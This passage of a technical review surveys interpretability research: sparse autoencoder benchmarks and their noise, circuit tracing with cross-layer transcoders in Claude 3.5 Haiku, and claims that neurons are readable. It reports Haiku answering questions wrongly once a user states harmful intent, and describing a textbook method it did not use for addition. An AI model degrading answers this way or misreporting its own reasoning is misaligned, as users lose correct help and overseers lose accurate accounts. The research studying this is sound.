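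The choice of latent may also explain part of the poor results. A latent that responds to a concept in the input may do little to produce it in the output, and labels based on a latent's output are more useful for control. SAEs have sometimes done better than the alternatives. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) wanted to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, using few labelled examples. Removing SAE latents worked better than their baselines. Smith and colleagues regard such successes as somewhat niche, since they involve simple concepts that an SAE can easily capture.

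### Discovery without labels

All of these comparisons start with a concept that someone has already named, and most supply labelled examples of it, which a researcher could use to train an ordinary probe. The main argument for SAEs, however, is that they produce candidate concepts before anyone has a particular question, so they can reveal concepts that nobody thought to label. Peng and colleagues made this argument in 2025, and Lamsiyah and colleagues also think that probing results don't rule out using SAEs for open-ended discovery.

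Some of the evidence comes from the DeepMind study, in which Smith and colleagues looked for the latents that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. A probe trained on that data could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. The team removed this and other accidental differences before running the comparison, and removing them probably helped the ordinary probe reach its near-perfect score. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone without reading through the data.

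Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a well-known data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. So many of the labels were wrong that one latent predicted grammaticality about as accurately as the labels did. Marks and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to find and remove a bias in a classifier, and Smith and Brinkmann (2024) used them to find undesirable features in a model that scores answers according to human preferences.

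The baselines are strong here too. Kantamneni and colleagues could find the same flaws in data sets without an SAE, for example by reading the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe. This still requires a labelled data set to train the probe, so it doesn't cover searches without labels. The evidence that SAEs help with such searches is mostly individual cases, and Smith and colleagues find debugging mysterious model behaviour the most promising use.

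The flaws described above also matter less for discovery than for detection. A latent that misses some cases, or that appears in only one of two training runs, can still give a researcher a hypothesis to test by other means.

### How far to trust the scores

Most new SAE designs are evaluated on SAEBench, a collection of tests that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025. In May 2026, Chanin examined whether its scores distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. He first ran each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. He then used the spread of the results to calculate how large a difference between two SAEs must be for a single run of each to detect it reliably.

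| Test | What it measures | Score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | How well one latent detects a known concept | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| The same, with 113 data sets instead of 5 | As above | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated labels | Whether a label predicts where its latent is active | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | Whether edits to latents change one fact and leave others alone | 0.706 | 0.004 |
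| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | Whether removing latents removes a bias from a classifier | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | Whether removing latents harms one classifier and spares related ones | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Some published differences are smaller than this. For example, Korznikov and colleagues summarise their single-latent probing results as 0.72 for full training and 0.69 for the handicapped version, a gap within the noise Chanin measured on the same layer of the same model. This supports their point that the test can't distinguish the two, but it also means the test can't show they are equal.

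Chanin next scored SAEs throughout training, reasoning that a good test should give higher scores as they learn. When the tests removed 500 latents, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell instead. He then used synthetic data with known features, so he could include an ideal SAE with the correct directions and activations. Spurious correlation removal, in its standard setting, ranked this ideal SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. The standard score for targeted probe perturbation was unrelated to how well an SAE's directions matched the true features. Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

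Sparse probing did track the true quality of the synthetic SAEs, and the version with 113 data sets was the most reliable test overall, but even that version had trouble detecting small differences between SAEs. Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained from three random starts. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best for each of the three random starts. Developers usually compare variants that differ this little, so many claims that one SAE design improves on another rest on differences too small for these tests to detect.

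Scores for automated labels have a separate problem. In one common test, a language model reads a latent's label and a passage with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored results for 500 GPT-2 small latents on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAEs. The passages that activate a latent are 17 tokens long, and the software cuts them so that the strongest activation usually falls on the ninth. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked requires neither the label nor the passage, yet it was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive passages, while the language models were right 83.8% of the time.

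The size of that lead is uncertain, because Neuronpedia does not store the marks and Chen had to reconstruct them from the software's code. When the marks on inactive passages were placed at random, the rule scored 88.0%, and its lead was no longer statistically significant. In the few cases where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, the language models rarely followed it. They may well have been judging the labels as intended, but a high score on these passages can't establish that. SAEBench shows its passages without marks, so this shortcut doesn't exist there. The labels do contain real information. Chen also tested 49 latents on passages cut at random points, and one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real activations, compared with 0.01 when Chen shuffled the labels among latents.

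An SAE can have a high average interpretability score even if the latents it relies on most are unreadable. Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical SAE in which a few unreadable latents do all the reconstruction, while a huge number of others each respond to one particular pair of tokens. Nearly every latent would have a clear label, so the average score would be excellent. They recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it is active. Zhang and Wang's *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) found a milder form of this problem in hundreds of real SAEs. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents made up 7.8% of the total activation on a typical input, and in some SAEs they made up more than 30%. The latents with the largest shares were systematically harder to interpret, and more of them had near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang warn that this distorts circuit tracing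 in particular, because it attributes most of the model's output to the latents that account for most of the activation.

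## Tracing circuits in production models

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a model. It doesn't show how the latents in one layer produce those in the next, because the MLP between them combines its inputs through thousands of neurons. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing these steps by replacing the MLPs with components that are easier to interpret. They applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model.

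### Transcoders

A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input:

a = JumpReLU(W_e x)

ŷ = a_1·d_1 + a_2·d_2 + … + a_m·d_m

Here x is the MLP's input and ŷ approximates its output. An SAE has almost the same equations but reconstructs x instead. Each transcoder latent therefore works like a rule, where its row of W_e determines which inputs activate it and d_i is what it then adds to the residual stream. A single latent could favour "mind" after "keep that in", while the MLP might spread the same computation over many polysemantic neurons.

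Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer, but has a separate output vector for the MLP of that layer and of every later one. The rebuilt output of layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} D_{ℓ′→ℓ} a_ℓ′

where a_ℓ′ lists the strengths of the latents in layer ℓ′, and the columns of D_{ℓ′→ℓ} are their output vectors for layer ℓ.

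The cross-layer design shortens explanations because models often amplify the same information across successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer version needed only Copenhagen latents in the first layer. But the original model may work in steps. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced one another along the way, which the cross-layer version does not show.

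Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents for a small 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the small model had an average of 88 latents active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had an average of 235 active latents and an error of about 21.7%.

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder, while keeping the original attention layers, gives a replacement model that can run by itself. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, since the team kept only those where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Even so, a replacement that disagrees this often can't stand in for the original in general. Errors accumulate because those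 in early layers alter the inputs to later ones.

### A replacement that is linear for one prompt

The researchers therefore build a corrected replacement for each prompt they study. They run the original model, record its attention weights and layer normalisation scales, and hold both fixed. They also add the transcoder's error at each layer and position to the rebuilt MLP output there.

This "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee the match, so it is no evidence that the explanation is right. What the researchers gain is linearity. Apart from the latents' own thresholds, only additions and multiplications by fixed matrices remain, so they can calculate how much latent s contributes to the input of latent t:

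A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

The weight w_{s→t} is the dot product of what s writes with what t reads, summed over every route between them, including those through attention heads. As a made-up example, suppose a "Texas" latent has strength 3 and its outputs in the layers before a "say Austin" latent add up to (1, 0.5). If the "say Austin" latent reads along (0.4, 0.2), the weight is 0.5 and the contribution is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If a "say a capital" latent contributes another 1.0 and an error term 0.5, the total is 3.0. The "say Austin" latent then has strength 3.0, provided this is above its threshold.

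An attribution graph draws these contributions as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. Error terms have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the graph needs pruning. The software takes the absolute size of each contribution and rescales the inputs to every node so that they sum to 1. It then multiplies along each path. In the example, "Texas" supplies half of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" supplies 40% of the input to the output "Austin", the path through both carries 20%. With A as the matrix of rescaled contributions, the sum over paths of every length is

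B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The software keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the arrows. On one prompt about an acronym, 55 nodes remained. Researchers then label the remaining latents based on the texts that activate them and group similar ones by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

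### From Dallas to Austin

The companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues begins with a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer from similar sentences, or it might first identify the state as Texas.

The graph contains both an indirect path through "Texas" and direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". In the indirect path, "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents, and "capital" latents activate a group that favours naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming groups together activate latents that favour the word "Austin". The group labels are approximate. One "Texas" latent, for example, responds to discussions of the state's laws and government.

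These findings describe the replacement model, so the researchers tested them on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. After choosing the groups of latents, they set each group to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" latents but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

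They also swapped the middle step, using latents for California from the graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the "Texas" latents in the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap also worked with other places, although those that are not US states needed a stronger intervention.

Some of these tests provide stronger evidence than others. The researchers also keep attention fixed during the interventions, so the direct effect of one latent on another follows almost automatically from the vectors that define the arrow between them. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is whether effects further along, and on the output, match the graph's predictions. The change to "Sacramento" passes this test, so it is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state, although it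 doesn't measure how much the direct path contributes.

### Rhymes planned in advance

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model plans its rhymes, though they had expected it to choose a rhyming word only at the end of the line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The graph for "like" led back to the same "rabbit" latents, through latents that respond to comparisons.

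When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, usually after building a sentence to suit it. In the first poem, the intervention worked only at the line break. The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the transcoder lacked the right latents or because the model doesn't always plan. Researchers have since repeated the rhyme result with a method that describes activations in words.

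The result only partly carries over to open models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes that word and shapes the text leading up to it. A simple case is "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably. Setting its "accountant" latents to zero made "an" less likely, but this effect mostly vanished when the researchers blocked the indirect effects through other latents. The "accountant" latents therefore promote "an" mainly through other latents.

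In rhyming couplets, changing the latents for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line made the larger models end the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test whether the earlier words of the second line had prepared for that rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the altered second line and the original one. The models, still steered towards the new rhyme, produced it about equally often after either version. So these models carry a rhyme sound forward but show little sign of choosing earlier words to lead up to it. Planning improved with size on the simpler tasks, so scale is a plausible reason for the difference from Claude.

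### Two paths through a sum

For 36 + 59, the graph shows Claude 3.5 Haiku estimating the size of the answer while separately working out its last digit. The first path combines "about 36" with "about 60" to get a sum near 92. The second uses a latent that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Together, the two paths give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the textbook method instead.

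Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such lookup latents. A latent's input is a sum of one term for each number, f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y), up to a constant. It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If a latent fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it seems to represent "the sum is 5", but it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. To detect only sums of 5, the model has to recognise particular pairs first and combine the results in a later layer.

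When the researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the rough size of the original answer. Suppressing the latents for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92. The lookup latent was also active outside arithmetic, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year 1995 from the volume number and the year the journal began. Replacing this latent with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

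Kantamneni and Tegmark give a different picture of addition. They found that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like rotations, much as the small model trained on modular addition did. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues conclude in a joint report by five research groups that transcoders can "shatter" such geometry into separate latents, because they are trained to preserve information but not shape. A graph also shows only one calculation, such as 36 + 59, so researchers have to compare many graphs to learn how the model adds any two numbers.

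### Declining and inventing answers

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replies that it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced this answer to a group of "can't answer" latents that are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. When the question is about Michael Jordan, latents for familiar names and known answers suppress this group, and the model answers "Basketball". Activating the "known answer" latents on the question about Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess.

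This mechanism suggests one way that models come to invent answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write. Several of the "known answer" latents were weakly active, presumably because his name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Here the model seems to have treated a familiar name as a sign that it could answer.

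The account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" latents did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions needed strengths far above normal. The suppressed latents were also hard to find, because an attribution graph shows only active latents. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, so they show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are. Even these cases capture only a small fraction of what the model computes. A trained researcher can often spot the key steps in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, though testing that understanding takes longer.

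The transcoder also has to be trained before this work can start. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million latents for the open model Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and that training one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

To check the graphs more systematically, the researchers took the graphs for 20 prompts, removed each latent in them one at a time, and measured the effect on later latents. The graphs' predicted influences had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The researchers also made the same small changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they became less similar over further layers. Short stretches of a graph are therefore more reliable than long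 chains.

Some failures come from the transcoder. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the team could not trace the refusal to its source. Latents can also be too specific. The team collected twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders made this worse.

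### Why a head attends where it does

The largest gap is in explaining attention. The method takes the attention weights as given, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended where it did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally" but omits the induction mechanism, in which an attention head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

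Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of the gap four months later. Their starting point is the attention score x_qᵀ W_QK x_k. If SAEs split both the current token's vector x_q and the other token's vector x_k into latents, with strengths a_i and b_j, the score splits into pairs:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j) + terms for biases and errors

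For the second "Aunt", the attention heads that matter respond to latents for names in general and latents for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle latents from what these heads read at "Sally", the model predicted generic names for aunts.

They also found that the model can check a statement without first working out the right answer. For "The color of a banana is yellow?", one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set when it doesn't. Changing "yellow" to "red" in these heads' input flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

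With this extension, the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two latents, so Kamath and colleagues placed an SAE at every layer to keep each route to a single step. Because the SAEs don't replace the MLPs, effects that pass through the MLPs are no longer linear. The pairs also explain a head's score for only one token, while the softmax makes each token's share of attention depend on the scores of the others, so it can still be hard to find out why a head gave another token little attention.

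### Wrong answers under stated harmful intent

The most detailed use of this extension concerns questions with two possible answers. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of November 2025, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave 129 such questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

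Three explanations seemed possible: the model might no longer represent the right answer as right, a late layer might reverse the choice, or something might disrupt the attention heads that normally pick out the right answer. Kamath and colleagues had found that these heads attend to answers where "correct answer" latents are active. In 93% of cases, those latents were still more active on the right answer, so the model usually still had the information. But the heads no longer attended reliably to the right answer, which rules out a reversal that happens only after the attention step.

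One latent stood out at the position from which these heads attend. In ordinary text, it activates when the assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Setting this "refuse and redirect" latent to negative values raised accuracy to 93% and shifted the heads' attention back towards the right answers. Changing the latent only in the input to some middle-layer heads worked equally well.

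The latent barely interacts with the "correct answer" latents. It interacts with latents for harmful phrases and reduces attention to the tokens carrying them. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of latents. The result looks more like interference than a deliberate choice of the wrong answer, since a model that consistently chose wrong answers would score close to zero. The score of 48.1% is about what guessing would give.

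The steering result is strong evidence that the latent can control the behaviour, but the rest of the circuit is less certain. If harm latents on the right answer drive attention away from it, suppressing them there should help, but this did not work consistently. Making the wrong answer look more harmful did raise accuracy, to 81%. Error terms also interact with the "refuse and redirect" latent in ways the researchers could not explain. They present the study as preliminary. The base model, before assistant training, answered every question correctly even with the harmful statements, so the behaviour appeared during later training.

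### Open models and better replacements

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method for open models, with graphs that anyone can explore on Neuronpedia. The joint report describes what several groups found with it and with their own versions. Gemma 2 2B also gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas, again alongside a direct path. In GPT-2, some of the latents that complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year apply only to years near 1711, and one favours even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones with a similar number of parameters, but not dramatically.

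Cross-layer transcoders have become easier to train. With the library *CLT-Forge* (2026), one machine with eight GPUs took 17 hours to train one for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 latents per layer. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained one for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. They allow 360 active latents per token across the whole model, and the split among layers is learned during training. The middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct, and one of them averages about 14 active latents per token, while the last layer averages about one.

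| Design | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |
| TopK, same number in each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| TopK, shared across layers | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |

Most of the improvement over JumpReLU comes from using TopK, and sharing the latents across layers adds about half a percentage point. Fixing the total number of active latents also made each training step 2.9 times faster.

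Better graph scores don't necessarily mean a better replacement model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) separates how well a transcoder rebuilds MLP outputs from how well the whole replacement model predicts text when it runs by itself. In an example from the joint report, further training brought the predictions of a GPT-2 replacement closer to the original's, but slightly lowered the share of influence in its graphs that led back to the prompt instead of to error terms.

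Researchers can also simplify attention by changing the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training of GPT-2 that makes most attention weights zero. After this training, explaining 90% of a connection between two latents took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads, and computing a graph took minutes instead of hours.

Other researchers have changed what a graph explains. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a probe's score instead of an output token, so the graph shows which latents make a concept detectable. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to capture only the difference between a base model and a version trained to reason at length. Such reasoning models often write "Wait" and reconsider an answer. In one case where the proposed answer was 70, the graph traced "Wait"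 mainly to new latents that promote words like it, and partly to earlier uses of such words, with no meaningful contribution from the number 70. This suggests that the model wrote "Wait" without having found an error, but the graph leaves out the base model's own computation, which could also include a check for errors.

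## Neurons and weights as the units of analysis

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders add a second network to the model under study, so what researchers learn from them depends on how well that network imitates the original. Researchers accepted this limitation because the model's own neurons seemed unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata challenged that view in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most neurons can be read directly and that researchers had misread the classic evidence to the contrary.

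### Why researchers left neurons

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron from passages that activated it, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text, as Claude later did for SAE latents. The team scored each explanation by how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. By their most generous measure, only about 1.7% of neurons scored above 0.7, which means explaining about half of the variance. In the same year, the human rater in Bricken and colleagues' study gave the median neuron of a one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

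A low score in such a test can mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, that GPT-4 explained it poorly, or that GPT-4 made poor predictions from a good explanation. The tools improved, and by 2024 an automated procedure had described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its descriptions averaged 0.61 on an automated quality score, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote for a subset of the neurons. But by then most of the field had moved to learned dictionaries.

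### Rereading the evidence for superposition

If superposition explained why neurons respond to several things, the combinations would be arbitrary. A network short of neurons would put unrelated things together because they don't interfere, and many other combinations would have worked almost as well. Knowing which things share a neuron would then reveal almost nothing about the network. Cammarata thinks the combinations are mostly not arbitrary. He begins with the image model InceptionV1, where he and Chris Olah had found some of the original evidence.

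Their best-known circuit seemed to show a car feature spreading into a set of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with this pattern. The neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars also has a simpler explanation. It responds to a V shape that both have, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

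Cammarata blames much of the remaining difficulty in interpreting neurons on the architecture. When he and Olah first studied InceptionV1, they found almost none of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. With later design changes, which engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret, although the model's size and training data are the same. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general, without mixing unrelated things, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

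This is good evidence that a network with too few neurons doesn't have to mix unrelated concepts, at least in image models. It also suggests why toy models of superposition behave differently. Most of their features are independent of one another, so a network with too few neurons for all of them has no broader category to represent instead. When Elhage and colleagues made features occur together, the networks sometimes merged them, which resembles what Cammarata describes.

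He proposes that neurons that still seem to do several unrelated things develop through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its range step by step during training, each step building on an earlier one. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron would look polysemantic to anyone who hadn't followed it through training and seen how these are connected.

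Recursive generalization is a little too easy to use as an explanation after the fact, because people can find some chain of associations between almost any two concepts. A control would be to pair the meanings of different neurons at random and count how often someone can connect them as well as the meanings of a single neuron. A better test would be to look at a neuron halfway through training and predict what else it will start responding to.

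### Counting the jobs of a neuron

Cammarata's headline figure concerns "neuron poles", which come from the design of current language models. In the first transformers a neuron's activation was never negative. Most recent models use gated neurons, which take two dot products with their input x and multiply the results:

n = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),  where SiLU(z) = z·σ(z)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so g · x acts as a gate, while u · x sets the sign. If g · x is 2, the gate's value is about 1.76. Multiplying this by u · x gives an activation n of 2.64 when u · x is 1.5, and −2.64 when it is −1.5. The neuron adds n times its output vector w to the residual stream, so the two activations push the stream in opposite directions. Each sign is called a pole, and the two poles can have different functions.

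In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

Cammarata also warns that the number depends on the threshold for weak activations. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone has to decide whether these are offshoots or separate jobs. The software also made errors because it considered only the preceding context. It gave the Titanic neuron unrelated jobs when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come. In the smaller sets that he examined more closely, looking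 at strong activations, the share of neurons that were not arbitrary mixtures was closer to 97%. He puts little weight on any single score, and says he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

Counting poles also gives a more favorable figure than counting neurons. If 90% of poles have a single function and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have a single function on each side, and even in those neurons the two functions may differ.

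The gap between this estimate and the median score of 0 in 2023 comes partly from the thresholds. Bricken and colleagues deliberately rated neurons over their whole range of activation strengths, whereas Cammarata argues that the top of the range is what matters. The models also differ, and the 2023 one had only one layer and 512 neurons. Applying both procedures to one modern model would show how much of the gap is due to progress in models and tools.

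The essay drew enthusiasm and sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes two of the sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because a neuron can have a clear label even if nobody knows how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

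### Removing the weak activations

If weak activations hardly matter to the model, it is reasonable to ignore them when deciding what a neuron does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. This model uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time.

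When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts to zero at every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later parts of the model came from activations above the 97th percentile of its range or below the 3rd.

The measure is an average over ordinary text, and a small rise in loss can hide a lot. If the original loss were 2.0, it would rise to about 2.06. On the hypothetical curve used earlier for GPT-4's SAE, where a loss of 2.24 was equivalent to losing nine-tenths of the training computation, 2.06 would be equivalent to losing a little under half. The average can also conceal damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues separately consider restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, the small positive values that arise when both of a neuron's dot products are negative. In the example above, if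 g · x were −1 and u · x were −1.5, the activation would be 0.40.

Sparsity also doesn't show whether individual neurons have clear meanings, because a model could rely on a few strong activations at each token even if every neuron responded to an arbitrary mixture of features. The most strongly activated 7.8% of neurons also change from token to token, so nobody can discard the others.

Tigges and colleagues studied what neurons mean by tracing, for each passage, which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped passages with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method tests whether a neuron plays the same part in the computation across passages, rather than whether the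 texts that activate it look alike. That is arguably the better test for explaining a model, but a neuron can then count as having one function even though its texts have little in common. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

The company's AI agents also ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict activations token by token well enough to repair 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, and write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

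Random text makes the detection test easy, as it does when researchers test the labels of SAE latents. The accuracy would also mean less if researchers used the description to search for activations. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in a hundred, and the model is right 95% of the time both on passages that activate it and on passages that don't. Of 10,000 passages, the model would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly flag 495 of the others. Only about one in six flagged passages would actually activate the neuron.

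The 73% is a stronger result because it measures an effect on the model's predictions. But it is a share of only the repairable damage, and the test covers only the range where the neuron is highly active. For example, if removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible repair recovers 0.008, then 73% of that is 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage. The test also leaves all the other neurons intact. If descriptions replaced every neuron at once, each layer would compute from slightly wrong inputs, and the errors would add up as they do in transcoder replacement models.

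If text written to match a neuron's description strongly activates the neuron, the description captures one cause of its activity, but it may leave out others.

The results of all three tests depend on which texts the team used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a pseudonymous reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) asks what those texts were and suggests harder ones: patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, tokens known to cause odd behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks. A safety team would most want explanations of what the model does with these inputs. The reply also proposes a sensible baseline, that a description of what the model is doing should predict its behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

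Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in models turning out to be readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This makes work from outside Goodfire more valuable, though it is not evidence against the results.

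### Judging neurons by what they write

Some of that work came from Anthropic's fellowship programme two weeks later. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpret neurons by their outputs. A neuron may fire for many reasons, but it can only add a multiple of one fixed vector w, so they use the Jacobian lens to translate that vector into words.

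One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the residual stream both on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by the prompts that activate it, the neuron looks polysemantic, and an earlier automated description of those activations doesn't mention the name. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the negative of its output vector w, and someone who read w itself would miss "John".

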